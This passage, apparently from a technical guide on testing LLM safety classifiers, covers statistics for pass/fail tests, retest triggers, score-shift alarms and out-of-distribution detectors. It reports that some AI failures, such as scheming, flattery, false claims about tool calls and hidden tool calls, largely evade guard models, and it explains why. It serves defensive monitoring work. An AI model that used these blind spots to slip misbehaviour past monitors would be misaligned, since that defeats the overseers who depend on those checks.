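((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))ⁿ

A test of 138 items with no errors is half as likely if the true error rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.5%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the 1% rate at one in three. That is a modest change, and its size depends on the choice to compare 1% with 0.5%. Telling 1% from 0.1% would take fewer items.

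The ladder also assumes no misses. By Kaur's formula for a single failure, a test with one miss among the 138 items leaves the odds almost unchanged. Most of the classifiers in the earlier sections missed far more than 1% of harmful items on at least some new content, so their developers could not use the ladder for that content.

Two further assumptions are harder to check. The items must be roughly independent, so 138 rewordings of one prompt don't qualify. They must also represent the content the classifier will process in deployment. Kaur points out that without some link between test and deployment, a perfect test result sets no limit on the deployment failure rate. For example, a classifier could miss everything in a category that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of the real traffic.

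The unit matters for human red teaming as well. Kaur counts 100 prompts from one tester, each based on the reply to the last, as a single trial. The evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often such campaigns break good and bad systems. If they break 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, one failure cuts the odds that the system is bad to a ninth of their previous value. If they break 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds only to two-thirds. A developer could estimate these rates by running the same campaign against a classifier with known weaknesses, but few developers report doing this.

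### When to test again

Results apply to one version of a classifier, at one threshold, tested on the content available at the time. A change in any of these can make the results out of date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the generator, or new text around the user's prompt | First tier, and the baseline if the classifier is a probe |
| A successful attack that belongs to no tested family | Second tier, with the new family as another group |
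| A new language, product or group of customers, or longer inputs | Third tier |
| New rules about what counts as harmful | Everything, after relabelling the affected items |
| A retrained classifier or a new threshold | Everything |

An operator knows about most of these changes in advance, but new attacks and gradual changes in what users ask come without notice, so the operator needs a way to detect them.

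### Alarms for a shift in scores

A shift alarm monitors the classifier's scores, which the operator has even without labels. In June 2026, Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores below any chosen value. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the latest ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25.

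The test used four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, mixed languages and known jailbreaks. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. A run counted as a success if the alarm went off after the change but not before it, and did not go off in a matching stream with no change.

The alarm succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. In the rest, it went off either too early or also in the matching stream. With the shorter window, it took 40 prompts on average to react. Among the 500-prompt streams without a change, 2.0% to 9.5% had a false alarm, depending on the classifier. At the same rates, a service with a million prompts a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily, so it would need a much stricter setting.

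The alarm detects changes in scores, which don't necessarily mean that a classifier has become less accurate. Most of the changed prompts in the study were harmful and followed harmless ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. A classifier can also become less accurate without setting it off. Leong ran a small test with 22 attacks that one of the classifiers had wrongly given low scores. Most of these scores were similar to those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

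Attacks are also rare in real traffic. In a simulation, changed prompts had to make up about 20% of the traffic before the KS alarm detected them 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, its false alarm rate on varied harmless traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and the study doesn't resolve the difference. A shift alarm is therefore better suited to detecting a change that affects much of the traffic, such as a new group of customers, than to detecting a few attackers.

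Varied traffic also raised the KS alarm's false alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% on a harmless mixture of chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Setting the alarm level on a sample of the same mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test with only one classifier, but the remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway.

### Detectors for unfamiliar conversations

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges each conversation separately and estimates how far it is from the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such detectors can catch failures that a guard model misses in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). They trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, so they could be fairly sure that those kinds were new to the guards.

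They used two main measures of unfamiliarity. They calculated perplexity with a language model trained on the safe conversations. Mahalanobis distance shows how far the guard model's activations are from those for safe training conversations, taking into account how much the activations normally vary. The combined score is:

guard score + λ × OOD score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations. They set every threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

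| Harmful conversations | Guard model alone | With both OOD measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

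The mean rises by almost eight points, but three kinds of failure still go almost undetected. The authors think false claims about tool calls are hard to detect because only a few words in the conversation are unusual, so averaging the perplexity over the whole text hides them. The gain also depends on the underlying model, and across six models it ranged from 8.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.4 for Gemma 2 27B, which may have been poorly trained.

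Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, and a detector that flags them all would be unusable. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The threshold still gave a false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations, so an operator who checked only those would not have expected so many false positives in Swahili.

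Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure reduced the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on harmful conversations, including familiar kinds, stayed at 44.8%. An operator can therefore correct such false alarms quickly once someone has reviewed a few examples. Until then, it makes more sense to send unfamiliar conversations to a reviewer than to block them.

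Adding every newly discovered failure to the training data doesn't reliably prepare a guard for the next one. In a leave-one-out test with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Feng and colleagues trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven kinds of failure. Recall on the omitted kind rose from 14.4% to 70.2% for scheming, but only from 0.0% to 0.3% for insecure code.

*AdaptiveGuard*, by Yang, Fu and colleagues, describes a guard that triggers its own retraining. It uses Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar prompts, then updates a small part of its weights on them. It identified new jailbreaks with a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, and usually reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates. These figures are hard to compare with those of Feng and colleagues, because the guard's training had included jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input.

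After the final updates, the guard had a median F1 of 85% on familiar prompts. This result checks the baseline, but an update meant for one attack could change recall on other attacks or the FPR on unusual harmless prompts. A developer who uses automatic updates therefore needs to run the tiers automatically too, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse.
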